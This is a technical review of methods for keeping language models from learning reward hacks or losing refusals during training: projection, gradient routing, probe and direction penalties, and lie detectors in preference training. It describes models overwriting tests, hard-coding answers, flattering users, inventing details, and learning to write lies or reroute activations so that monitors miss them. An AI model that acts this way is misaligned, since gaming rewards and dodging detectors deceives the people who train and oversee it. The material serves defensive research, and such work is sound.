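Avoiding a direction at the start of training may not be enough, even under plain gradient descent. Springer and colleagues tried to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data, such as maths problems, weakens a model's refusals. In a space with billions of dimensions, two unrelated updates should be almost at right angles, so learning maths should barely change the weights that matter for refusal.

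Their theorem starts from weights θ\* at which the model already gives ideal answers for some skill, such as refusing harmful requests. They define damage as the fall in the average log-probability of those answers. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the damage is approximately

½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each change of weights affects the answers. The theorem then needs three conditions:

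1. Low-rank sensitivity: F is large along a few directions and close to zero along the rest. Let P be the projection onto those few.
2. Initial orthogonality: the gradient g of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component in that sensitive subspace.
3. Curvature coupling: the gradient turns towards the subspace as training proceeds. Formally, the vector F^½P(∇g)g has length at least γ, where γ is positive and ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss.

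After gradient descent with very small steps for a time t, the weights have moved by

θ(t) − θ\* = −tg + (t²/2)(∇g)g + terms of order t³

By the second condition, the first term hardly enters the sensitive subspace. The next term does enter it and grows as t². Damage grows with the square of the movement, so it should grow as γ²t⁴/8. Under this fourth-power law, training twice as long does 16 times the damage.

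A model with two weights, a and b, shows the mechanism. Suppose only b affects refusal, F is 1 for b, and the fine-tuning loss is L = −a − ab. At a = b = 0 the gradient is (−1, 0), so training raises a and does not change b. Once a is positive, the gradient for b is −a, so training raises b too. At first a is about t and b is about t²/2, so b is 0.005 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2. The damage, ½b², grows from 0.0000125 to 0.0002, a factor of 16, as predicted.

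The general proof has a gap because its bound on the damage subtracts an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. If both γ and the constant in the error term are 1, the bound γ²t⁴/8 − t³ is positive only when t exceeds 8, far outside the range where the approximation holds. The fourth-power law is correct in the two-weight example, which has no such error term, but the published proof doesn't establish it for language models. The less precise claim that curvature can bring training into directions it initially avoided doesn't depend on the exponent.

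The theorem also doesn't cover training that applies a projection at every step. In the example, deleting the gradient for b at every step keeps b at exactly zero, no matter how the loss curves. The theorem does rule out relying on a check at the start, such as by choosing fine-tuning data whose gradients are initially at right angles to the sensitive directions.

Springer and colleagues have a different reason for calling projection a "snapshot solution". The sensitive directions themselves may move during training, and some evidence suggests they do. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples steadily displaced the activation directions associated with refusal. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples, and up to 85.7% of harmful requests then succeeded. In one output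 matrix of the last layer, the sensitivity of refusals to weight changes rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions.

Guo, Chen and colleagues also found that training on harmless examples chosen for low conflict with the safety gradients broke refusals about as badly as training on random ones, which agrees with Springer and colleagues' warning about initial orthogonality. They measured that safety training had made refusals about a hundred times less sensitive to weight changes in most layers. This fits less well with Springer and colleagues' description of alignment as sitting in sharply curved directions.

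Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory in experiments. The Fisher matrices they estimated from 100 safe answers were close to low-rank, as the first condition requires. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had another model rate the answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. Full fine-tuning on 100 school maths problems raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to 3.42, but Llama's only from 1.11 to 1.38. With low-rank adapters, Llama's score stayed at 1.10, so the degradation that they call "structurally inevitable" does not always appear.

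They also computed how much each weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. After full fine-tuning, this overlap separated most damaging datasets from harmless ones, but with adapters the relationship was unclear. They didn't measure damage at different training times, estimate γ or train any model with a projection. The experiments therefore support the link between sensitive directions and damage, but not the fourth-power law.

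### From lost refusals to learned hacks

The theorem concerns a skill that training erodes by accident, whereas in reward hacking, training rewards the unwanted behaviour directly. At first the gradient may not favour hacking at all, because the model hasn't yet produced a hack. After the first successful hack, the gradient favours hacking directly. Springer and colleagues treat such direct overlap as a separate and simpler case, in which the movement grows with t and the damage with t², so curvature isn't needed to explain why a model learns to hack. The theorem also assumes that the starting model is already ideal, which fits poorly because reinforcement learning is meant to make the model better at the task.

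A simpler calculation is more relevant. If a small step of size η follows the projected gradient instead of the full one, the loss changes by about

−η‖(I − P)g‖²

where P now projects onto the deleted directions. Chen, Hao and colleagues prove this to show that their models can still learn to answer harmless requests. For a rewarded hack, it has the opposite implication. Unless the whole hacking gradient lies in the deleted directions, the projected update still makes the hack more likely, only more slowly. The same holds for TDGA. Any part of the hacking gradient that falls within the trusted subspace still teaches the hack, which may be what happened at K = 5 and K = 10 after step 200. Longer runs would show whether K = 1 prevents hacking or delays it further.

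The evidence that sensitive directions move is relevant to both kinds of projection. Wu and Tang's shortcut direction in activations barely moved during training, but the directions of weight updates may be less stable. Deng, Huang and colleagues mention positive early results from re-estimating the trusted directions as training proceeds, but give no figures. Each new estimate would have to come from clean examples, because directions taken from the reinforcement learning run would include any hack the model had begun to learn.

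## Sending unwanted updates to a part that is deleted

Unlike projection, gradient routing lets the model learn the hack. It confines the learning to a separate set of weights, which the developer deletes before anyone uses the model.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the method. In the version that best fits reward hacking, the original weights stay frozen and the model gets two new adapters, one to keep and one to delete. Both are active while the model generates its answers. A rule then determines which adapter each answer's gradient may change.

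| Answer | Kept adapter | Disposable adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a hack | no update | update |
| Not flagged | update | update |

### Why it helps to let the model learn the hack

Suppose a single score measures the tendency to hack. The kept adapter contributes r, the disposable one contributes f, and training on hacks stops once r + f reaches 1. Every hack raises f, but only unflagged hacks raise r. If the rule flags a share p of the hacks and both adapters respond equally strongly, r grows 1 − p times as fast as f and ends at

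r = (1 − p) / (2 − p)

The kept adapter ends up with a third of the tendency to hack when half of the hacks are flagged, and about 9% of it when 90% are flagged.

If the developer has only one adapter and deletes the gradients of flagged hacks, the unflagged hacks still push that adapter until it reaches 1. Flagging half of the hacks only makes this take about twice as long. Under routing, the disposable adapter supplies most of the hacking, which leaves less for the kept adapter to learn.

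Reinforcement learning has no fixed target of this kind, but GRPO has a similar effect because a hack's advantage shrinks to zero as hacks come to make up the whole group.

### Absorption

The toy case assumes that unflagged hacks change both adapters equally. Cloud and colleagues argue that the split is often more favourable because of an effect they call absorption. Once training on flagged examples has built features for a behaviour in one part of the network, those features also help with related unflagged examples. The model's errors on those examples are then smaller, so training builds fewer of the same features elsewhere.

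Cloud and colleagues let the gradients for the word "California" change only one entry of the residual stream across most of the layers of a language model with 303 million parameters. After training, that entry was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not routed those words. Absorption seems to require both parts to run together. It did not occur with DEMix, an older design in which each text passes through only one module.

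Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much unwanted learning leaks into the weights that are kept. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and routed updates from the labelled Spanish into a small set of weights that they later deleted. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The remaining weights learned as much Spanish from these tokens as an ordinary model learns from 965,000, which is less than 1% as many. Larger models leaked less, though the largest they measured was still tiny by current standards.

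In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on models with up to 5 billion parameters. In a test with half of the labels missing, it isolated dangerous knowledge better than filtering out the labelled data did. They leave open what happens when label errors aren't random, which matters for routing by a direction because its errors would depend on what the answer contains.

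These experiments remove knowledge, whereas a hack is behaviour that earns a reward. Cloud and colleagues tested routing on rewarded behaviour in a 5 × 5 grid, where a small network had to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The reward distinguished the diamond from the ghost in only some episodes. With this information available for 5% of the squares, routing did about as well as ordinary methods with six times as much. However, the ordinary baseline was weak, and stopping its training before it learns to exploit the unlabelled episodes closes most of the gap.

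### A hacking vector as the router

In all of these cases the developer has labels for some of the examples. A hacking direction could replace those labels. If an answer's component along that direction is high, its update would go to the disposable adapter.

A small project from mid-2026, vGROUT, tried this with Qwen3-4B and the overwrite-tests loophole. Its researcher used the mean difference in activations across about 20 pairs of hacked and clean solutions as the hacking vector. To save computing time, the researcher added four ready-made hacks to each batch of about 32 answers for the first 30 steps. Routing then appeared to work perfectly.

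| Direction used for routing | Hack rate after deletion |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 32.3% |
| Random direction | 9.4% |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0% |
| Hacked versus clean solutions | 0% |

Even a vector that contrasts vampires with werewolves detected fake tests, because the added hacks came from another source, while Qwen3-4B had written all of the other answers itself. The vectors were separating injected answers from self-written ones, which almost any meaningful direction could do because the two kinds of text differ in many ways.

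This problem was not visible in the comparison with the random direction, which did worse than the hacking vector, as one would expect if the hacking vector really tracked hacks. It became visible only in the comparison with a placebo that had a meaning of its own.

### The corrected test

The researcher then let the model discover the loophole by itself and checked how well different directions sorted its answers. *vGROUT first-hack bootstrap (Qwen3-4B, seed 43)* describes one such checkpoint, saved after ten training steps, when the first hack appeared. By then the model was solving about 37.5% of its training problems and hacking about 6.6%.

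The measure was an F-score that favours precision. With P as the share of flagged answers that are hacks (precision) and R as the share of hacks that get flagged (recall), it is

F = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

A perfect sorter scores 1. The researcher tried pairs written by hand and pairs that the model generated, and computed each direction at four places in the model.

| Where the direction was computed | True labels | Model's own pairs | Handwritten pairs | Vampires versus werewolves |
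|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Weight gradients | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Inside the adapter | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Adapter output | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

None of the directions found without labels scored above 0.5. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.45 would mean that 55% of the answers sent to the disposable adapter were not hacks, and that 55% of the hacks still updated the kept adapter.

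The scores also look noisy. In the weight gradients, the vampire vector scored far higher than the handwritten hacking pairs. The direction fitted on true labels should score highest, but at the adapter output it scored lower than the model's own pairs. Differences of about 0.1 may therefore mean little. Even 0.69 would be a poor score for a router, which suggests that the problem was partly the use of a single linear direction and not only the lack of labels.

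### Starting the adapters from opposite signs

The researcher also tried leaving out the router, so that every answer updated both adapters. One adapter started from the hacking direction and the other from its opposite, in the hope that hacks would mostly change the first. After 30 steps the model hacked 52.9% of the time. Deleting the first adapter cut this to 19.5%, and the remaining model solved 17.2% of the problems.

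That is a reduction of 63%, but the direction may have caused little of it. When the researcher swapped the signs, the model left after deletion hacked 22% of the time and solved 15%. The swap changed the hack rate by only 2.5 points, which is well within noise for 32 test prompts. Most of the reduction could come from deleting half of what the model had just learned, whichever half it was. To test this, the researcher would need a control that trains a pair of adapters from ordinary random starts and deletes one.

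Some of the remaining hacking may also predate the adapters. *vgrout-bootstrap-leetcode-s43* describes a starting model for the project's routing experiments that already hacked about 9% of the time after 20 warm-up steps. The project had merged the warm-up changes into the ordinary weights, so deleting an adapter can't remove them.

### Routing with a monitor that misses some hacks

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with labels. Its method, GRAFT, uses a monitor that detects only some kinds of hack. GRAFT's adapters are extra neurons in every layer of a frozen model.

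Ward and colleagues made several changes so that the monitor's verdict would not act as a second reward:

- They double the update that a flagged hack makes to the disposable adapter. An unflagged hack changes two adapters and a flagged one changes only one, so without the doubling, training would favour hacks that the monitor misses.
- They leave flagged answers out of the group's mean reward. Take the earlier group of 15 failures and one hack. The failures would normally get an advantage of −0.26, and the kept adapter would learn from those alone. With the hack left out of the mean, their advantage is zero.
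- They base Adam's rescaling on the gradients before routing, because it would otherwise partly cancel the doubling.

They also mix in some training with only the kept adapter active, so that the model still works after the deletion.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returns its solution and the test that checks it, and earns the reward if the solution passes that test. It can therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number appears once, or swapping in an easier problem. The monitor detected every case of the first hack and none of the other two.

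Before reinforcement learning, the model hacked 4.7% of the time and solved 60.2% of problems in a version without loopholes. After GRAFT and the deletion, it hacked 1.6% of the time and solved 79.2%, averaged over eight runs. Penalising flagged answers eliminated the first hack, but the model then removed the rule about the numbers in about 26% of its answers. Training two adapters without routing and deleting one left the model hacking about 22% of the time, so most of the reduction in hacking came from the routing. Preventative steering with a hacking vector only reduced the hacking, and the model solved fewer problems than with GRAFT.

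With the disposable adapter still in place, the model used the first hack in up to 38% of its answers, and the two hidden hacks never became common. A model that already earns the reward with one hack gains little by finding another. The experiment therefore shows that routing can keep a model from exploring hidden hacks, but it provides less evidence about whether deletion removes hidden hacks that the model has learned.

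There is some evidence that it can. Ward and colleagues gave the trained model LeetCode problems with visible tests, and it hard-coded the expected results in 30.8% of its answers, compared with 8.8% before reinforcement learning. Countdown-Code offers no opportunity for that hack. Deleting the disposable adapter lowered the rate to 7.6%, so the adapter had apparently learned something broader than the hack the monitor flagged. This generalisation was fragile, because in four of five other prompt formats the trained model hacked about as often as it had before training.

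Supervised fine-tuning is a cleaner test of missing labels because the model can't avoid hacks that are already in its data. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on records of coding agents, half of which contained hacks, and labelled a random 20% of the records with hacks. They tested it on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat. The model trained with GRAFT never hacked, while the untrained model hacked on about 30% of the tasks and a model trained with two adapters but no routing hacked on about 80%. Without the cheating prompt, most methods had hack rates below about 5%, so the test barely distinguished them. Each method had only one training run.

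Ward and colleagues don't attribute much of this to absorption. In exploratory runs with small models, the gradients of hacks did not clearly concentrate in the disposable adapter, although those of unlabelled Spanish had in Shilov and colleagues' experiments. A simpler explanation, as in the toy case, is that the disposable adapter already makes the hack likely, so the model learns less from each further hack.

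The type of adapter matters too. Two low-rank adapters on the same matrix give W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, and training on an unflagged answer tends to change both products in the same way. Ward and colleagues found that such adapters separated the behaviours less well than extra neurons did. vGROUT used low-rank adapters, so its weak results may not be entirely due to the direction.

### How precise a direction has to be

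In Countdown-Code, the monitor never flagged an honest answer, whereas the vGROUT vectors probably would have flagged them often. Neither project ran reinforcement learning with a router of intermediate quality, so we don't know how precise a direction needs to be. Shilov and colleagues did vary both missed examples and false alarms, but only with random errors. They found that routing usually removed more Spanish than filtering did, unless the labels caught all of it.

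A good AUC doesn't guarantee good precision. Wu and Tang's shortcut direction separated hacks from other answers with an AUC of 97.0. A direction with that AUC might flag 80% of hacks and 3.5% of other answers. Its precision then depends on how common hacking is.

| Share of answers that are hacks | Share of flagged answers that are hacks |
|---|---|
| 0.09% (Qwen3-4B before training) | 2% |
| 6.6% (the vGROUT checkpoint) | 62% |
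| 50% | 96% |

At the start, the disposable adapter would receive almost 50 honest answers for each hack. The kept adapter would lose little coding skill, since 96.5% of honest answers still update it. But the disposable adapter would hardly specialise in hacking while each successful hack has its largest advantage. A fifth of those hacks would also update the kept adapter. Flagging fewer answers would raise precision but let more early hacks update the kept adapter.

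Monitor errors that follow a pattern are probably worse than random ones. Ward and colleagues trained a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, on six toy tasks. In one of them, the model adds two numbers and can earn extra reward by inserting words such as "indeed" or "actually". With the original monitor, which caught about four fifths of the hacks the model produced before training, GRAFT removed nearly all hacking. When the researchers swapped the words that the monitor could and couldn't detect, it caught only about a fifth of those early hacks, and the final model hacked about 60% of the time. In other runs, they made the monitor miss 90% of detectable hacks at random, and GRAFT often still reduced hacking substantially.

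A direction is likely to misclassify certain kinds of answers consistently. If it misses one kind of hack, such as hard-coding, every instance of that hack will update the kept adapter. If it responds to any answer that contains a test function, honest work on tests will also update the disposable adapter, and the developer will delete that skill along with the hack.

Some alignment researchers have proposed using directions to split each gradient instead of sorting answers. The part inside a subspace linked to the unwanted behaviour would go to the disposable adapter, and the rest would go to the ordinary weights. This would need no threshold or labels, but the subspace would still have to hold most of the hacking gradient, because any hacking gradient outside it would reach the weights that the developer keeps.

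## Penalising a direction in the loss or the reward

A direction penalty changes the training objective by adding a term that penalises activations more the further they move along the unwanted direction, whereas hooks, projection and routing change how training carries out an update. Researchers can put the penalty in the loss or in the reward, and the choice affects how a model can avoid it.

### A cost on activations or a cost on answers

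Suppose a researcher wants to keep the component of an activation h along d below some level c. A penalty in the loss replaces the ordinary loss L with

L + λ · max(0, h·d − c)²

where λ sets the strength. If λ = 0.1, c = 2 and the component is 5, the penalty is 0.9 and its gradient at h is 0.6d. Backpropagation carries this gradient to the earlier layers, so the next step lowers the component on the same text. Layers after h receive no gradient from the penalty.

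In reinforcement learning, the researcher can instead subtract 0.9 from the answer's reward. The training program treats the reward as a plain number, so no gradient passes through h·d. The penalty makes the answer less likely relative to the others in its group, but doesn't directly push the model to represent the answer differently.

With a loss penalty, a model can keep writing the same hack but represent it with a smaller component along the direction d. A reward penalty mostly favours different answers, but it can also change the representation, because every update changes the weights that produce the activation h. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a probe penalty in the reward was enough to shift how Qwen3-4B represented its overwritten tests.

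If the researcher scores the activations of a separate, frozen model as it reads the answer, the model in training can't lower the score by changing its own activations.

| Where the penalty enters | Whose activations it uses | How training can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The model in training | A direct gradient changes how the model represents the same text |
| Reward | The model in training | The model writes other answers, or its representations drift |
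| Reward | A separate frozen model | The model writes other answers |

### How BLOCK-EM chooses what to penalise

BLOCK-EM puts the penalty in the loss. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested it on emergent misalignment in supervised fine-tuning, not on reward hacking. In the main experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. They wanted the model to learn to give bad financial advice without misbehaving on unrelated requests.

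The penalty applies to 20 SAE latents at layer 20 of the model's 32. The SAE has about 131,000 latents, so Ustaomeroglu and Qu narrowed them down in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned a copy of the model without any penalty, which made it misaligned. They ran this copy and the original on 44 prompts and kept the 250 latents whose average strength had risen most and the 250 whose strength had fallen most.
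2. They steered both models along each latent's direction. A latent induces misalignment if pushing the original model along it produces misaligned answers, and repairs misalignment if the opposite push improves the misaligned copy. They ranked the latents by the two effects together and kept the top 40 from each list.
3. They pushed along each remaining latent as hard as they could without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent. From the latents that could both induce and repair misalignment, they chose the 20 that repaired it best.

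Inducing misalignment with a latent shows that the latent can be sufficient for it, and repairing a misaligned model through the same latent comes close to testing whether it is necessary. Selecting latents this way is therefore stricter than selecting them by correlation. However, it requires a model that already misbehaves, so a developer who wanted to use it to block reward hacking would first have to let a model learn to hack.

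During the real fine-tuning run, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text as the model in training. Let zₖ be the strength of latent k in the model in training and zₖ⁰ its strength in the frozen copy. The penalty for a token is

Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)² + Σ max(0, zₖ⁰ − zₖ)²

where the first sum runs over latents that rise with misalignment and the second over latents that fall with it. The training program averages this over the tokens of the answers, multiplies it by λ and adds it to the loss.

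For example, if a latent of the first kind has strength 2 in the frozen copy and 3 in the model being trained, the penalty is 1. If it has strength 1.5 in the model being trained, there is no penalty. Directional ablation would delete the component even where the original model uses it. BLOCK-EM allows that use, which makes it easier to preserve performance on the intended task.

### BLOCK-EM after one epoch

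Without the penalty, 40% of the fine-tuned model's answers to 29 held-out prompts were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. At λ = 1,000 the rate was 21%, with hardly any incoherent answers. At λ = 100,000 it was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, so they may account for part of the drop. But even if all of them would otherwise have been misaligned, the rate would have been about 15%, well below 40%.

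A milder setting, λ = 13,000, gave a better balance. Ustaomeroglu and Qu reused the latents from financial advice while fine-tuning on six kinds of data, including bad legal advice and vulnerable code. Misalignment fell by 93% on average and incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points. The model's tendency to give the bad answers it was being trained on fell by only about 4%.

The layers after the penalty also seem to affect the balance between misalignment and incoherence. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32, misalignment from training on financial advice fell from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed near its usual level even at λ = 50,000. They repeated the whole procedure on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, and misalignment fell substantially in both.

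Penalising 20 random latents had no effect, but this is a weak control because a random latent is probably inactive on most text, which leaves the penalty little to act on. A more useful control penalised the 20 latents whose strength had changed most, without using steering tests to select them. This reduced misalignment only partly, so selecting latents by their causal effect helped. Shuffling which latents the penalty held down and which it held up also made the penalty less effective.

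A single direction would probably not have been enough. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied the number of blocked latents from 1 to 20, misalignment dropped sharply at around 13. The three latents they added just before the drop did little by themselves, which suggests the number blocked mattered more than any one latent.

These results concern a side effect of training, the spread of misalignment beyond the training task. The model still gave bad financial advice, which Ustaomeroglu and Qu count as a success because that was the training task. If the trained behaviour were a hack, the same method could leave it in place and only prevent it from spreading into broader misbehaviour. Even the broader misalignment returned when the model was trained for more epochs.

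### Why hacking rebounds

*When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026), a later version of *From Rebound to Remedy*, adds a penalty to the reward and tests it on hacking itself. It starts from the rebound described earlier, in which Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B fail at hacking, turn to honest solutions, and then return to hacking with tests that check nothing. The rebound occurred in all five training seeds for both models.

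One of Phi-4-mini's answers at step 5 shows how the early hacks failed. The problem was to decide whether two strings are one edit apart, and the model wrote a test that gave "no" as the correct answer for "abc" and "abdc", even though they differ by one inserted letter.

Wu and Tang argue that the models return to hacking because honest solutions earn too little reward. To test this, they used easier problems and let at most C correct answers per step contribute to the update, lowering C from 50 to 10 in stages. The lower the cap, the sooner both models returned to hacking. This is good evidence for their explanation, because the cap changes how much the models learn from honest solutions without changing the loophole.

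Advantage Modification tries to make hacking pay less. For each answer i, it takes the component sᵢ of an activation along the shortcut direction and compares it with the rest of the group:

zᵢ = (sᵢ − mean) / max(standard deviation, 0.1)

Answers with zᵢ at or below zero keep their reward r. The others get one of two reduced rewards:

- Additive: r′ = r − αz
- Multiplicative: r′ = r(1 − ασ(z))

Here α is the strength of the penalty and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which lies between 0.5 and 1 when z is positive. GRPO then computes the advantages from the new rewards. Wu and Tang also tested a penalty based on an outside language model's verdict. As before, they measured the share of problems solved without access to the tests.

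| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: solves | Llama-3.2-3B: hacks | Llama-3.2-3B: solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Additive, α = 2 | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Outside judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiplicative, α = 2 | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The multiplicative penalty worked similarly in newer models. It cut hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B, and both models solved more problems. Wu and Tang chose α = 2 from results on Phi-4-mini, so the results on the other models are a fairer test.

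### A discount that becomes a reversal

At α = 2, the multiplicative penalty that Wu and Tang describe as a discount reverses the sign of the reward whenever z is positive, because σ(z) is then above 0.5 and the factor 1 − 2σ(z) is negative. At z = 1, σ(z) is about 0.73, the factor is about −0.46, and a reward of 3.5 becomes about −1.6.

| Answer | No penalty | Additive, α = 2 | Multiplicative, α = 1 | Multiplicative, α = 2 |
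|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful hack, z = 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | −1.6 |
| Correct solution, z = 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | −0.9 |
| Correct solution, z below 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong solution that compiles, z below 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The hack earns more than a wrong solution in the first three columns of rewards, but less in the last. This may explain why Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell sharply between α = 1 and α = 2, from 84.0% to 24.9%, and then levelled off. Once a hack earns less than a wrong solution, GRPO's rescaling of the rewards cancels much of the effect of raising α further.

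The effect also depends on how common hacks are. Suppose all the hacks in a group have one score and all the other answers have a lower one. If a share p of the answers are hacks, each hack has

z = √((1 − p) / p)

A single hack among sixteen answers has a z of about 3.9, and any of these penalties makes it earn less than a wrong solution. A hack's z falls to 1 when half of the group hacks. With the multiplicative penalty at α = 1, a hack again earns more than a wrong solution once hacks make up about 24% of the group, and with the additive penalty at α = 2, once they make up about 31%. With the multiplicative penalty at α = 2, this never happens in this simplified case. Wu and Tang's models tried to rewrite the tests in a large share of answers from the first step, so hacks may have earned more than wrong solutions under the weaker penalties early in training.

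In practice, the scores of hacks and correct solutions overlap, so the penalty also reverses the reward for correct solutions with above-average scores. This did little damage when Wu and Tang closed the loophole. Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with the penalty and 15.2% without it. If the scores are roughly normal and unrelated to correctness, the average reward at α = 2 is still about 1.1 for a correct solution, compared with about 0.16 for a wrong one that compiles. The model can still learn to solve problems, though from a noisier signal.

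Second, a hack with a below-average score still receives the full 3.5 points. If every answer in a group hacks, roughly half go unpenalised, and training then favours hacks with a smaller component along the shortcut direction. Wu and Tang penalise only above-average scores to avoid rewarding a model for suppressing its score. But lowering a hack's score from z = 1 to just below average still raises its reward by about 5 points. They don't report whether the remaining hacks had unusually low scores, which would have been a sign of rerouting.

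Wu and Tang also didn't test a random direction as a control. At α = 2, a penalty along a random direction would reverse about half of the rewards, and that disruption might slow the learning of hacks. The comparison with the judge is uncertain too, because they don't give the size of the judge's penalty. If that penalty cancelled only part of the reward, a larger one might have worked as well as the shortcut direction. They say the judge did worse because it acts "only at inference time", but they applied its penalty during training.

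### Which token the score comes from

Wu and Tang write that they take the score from the activation at the last token of the prompt. If they did, the penalty would have no effect on training, apart from rounding errors. In these models, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. All sixteen answers in a group follow the same prompt, so they would all have the same score, every z would be zero, and no answer would lose any reward.

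The results are too different for that. Elsewhere, Wu and Tang describe projecting the activations of each rollout, so they probably took the score from the answer and described the step incorrectly. It is unclear which answer tokens they used. The test code comes at the end of the answer in their published examples, so if they used the last token, the score may partly reflect that the model has just written a test function, whether or not its activations represent taking a shortcut.

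A penalty on how the model reads the prompt is the same for every answer in a group, so it has to go into the loss rather than the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* tests such a penalty. The loss penalises any difference between the model's next-token predictions at each token of the prompt and those of a reference model. The penalty doesn't constrain the answers. On three tasks where ordinary training led to hack rates of up to 100%, training with the penalty kept the rate below 3% and matched or improved accuracy.

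The evidence that a loss penalty can prevent reward hacking is more direct here than in BLOCK-EM. But the penalty restrains every change in how the model predicts the prompt, so the result isn't evidence for a hacking direction.

### Penalising sycophancy

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe on the activations of the reward model, the separate network that rates answers. They used the probe to produce a sycophancy score S, then replaced the reward R with R − λS. They chose λ so that the penalty typically varied three quarters as much as the reward.

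They trained the probe on about 400 examples. A probe trained only on matters of opinion learned to penalise all agreement, so they added questions on which the user was sometimes right. Agreeing with a correct user then counted as not sycophantic.

To test the new reward, they had OpenChat-3.5 generate up to 32 comments on a poem and kept the one with the highest reward. In some prompts the user said they liked the poem, and in others that they disliked it. They measured sycophancy as how much more often the comment became more positive when the user said they liked the poem than when the user said they disliked it. Choosing from more comments increased sycophancy under the original reward from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but decreased it when the penalty was added. With a second reward model, Starling-RM, choosing from more comments decreased sycophancy even without the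 penalty, and adding the penalty decreased it further.

The experiment shows that the probe can identify the less flattering comments among those a model already writes. Some of the probe's training examples had the same form as the test, with a user who likes or dislikes a poem, so the test isn't demanding. Choosing the best of 32 comments doesn't change the model's weights, so the model couldn't learn flattery that the probe misses.

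*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* trains Qwen3-4B on a medical chat task in which patients suggest a diagnosis that is wrong half of the time. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and half a point for agreeing with a mistaken patient. Wong, Engels and Nanda trained a probe on other data and applied it to the model's own activations during reinforcement learning, with ten seeds. The probe was a small network with an attention head, so it could use more than one direction.

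A plain penalty, which lowered the reward for answers that the probe flagged, didn't reduce sycophancy. Wong and colleagues then dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, flagged more answers and replaced hard problems with easier ones. Each change contributed, and together they cut sycophancy by 22.4 percentage points, to the level reached by training without the loophole, while lowering performance by 1.2 points.

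The same approach worked less well when the model wrote biographies and earned reward by inventing details. The probe detected 68% of the invented material in its own training data but only about 30% of what the model invented during reinforcement learning. Even the improved version lowered hallucination by only 9 points.

### Lie detectors in preference training

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a linear probe for deception to help label the training data. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app in the background information has recommended unsuitable content to children, an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

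They trained the probe on 5% of the examples, using the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at its middle layer. They then simulated labellers who like a lie unless the probe exposes it. An undetected lie is worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The labeller prefers answer a to answer b with probability

exp(Rₐ) / (exp(Rₐ) + exp(R_b))

where R is the value of each answer. This gives an undetected lie a 73% chance of beating the truth. For a detected lie the formula gives 12%, although the paper states 5%.

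Cundy and Gleave trained the model on these preferences in two ways. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learned from the fixed pairs of answers. With GRPO, it wrote its own answers, and a reward model trained on the preferences scored them. Three of the resulting models illustrate the difference:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
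|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose steeply once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. If the detector caught each lie at random with probability p, a lie would earn 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p points on average, which exceeds the 1 point for the truth only when p is below a third. The models began to lie at a much higher detection rate, which suggests that they learned to write the lies that the detector misses. With DPO, the models could not try out their own lies during training, and deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

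The detector read the original model's activations, so the trained models could evade it only through their wording, not by hiding deception in their own activations. At the weakest penalties for departing from the starting model, answers followed a template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest" and then referred vaguely to the background. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a stronger penalty brought deception towards zero. The penalty's strength mattered much less when the detector caught about 91%.

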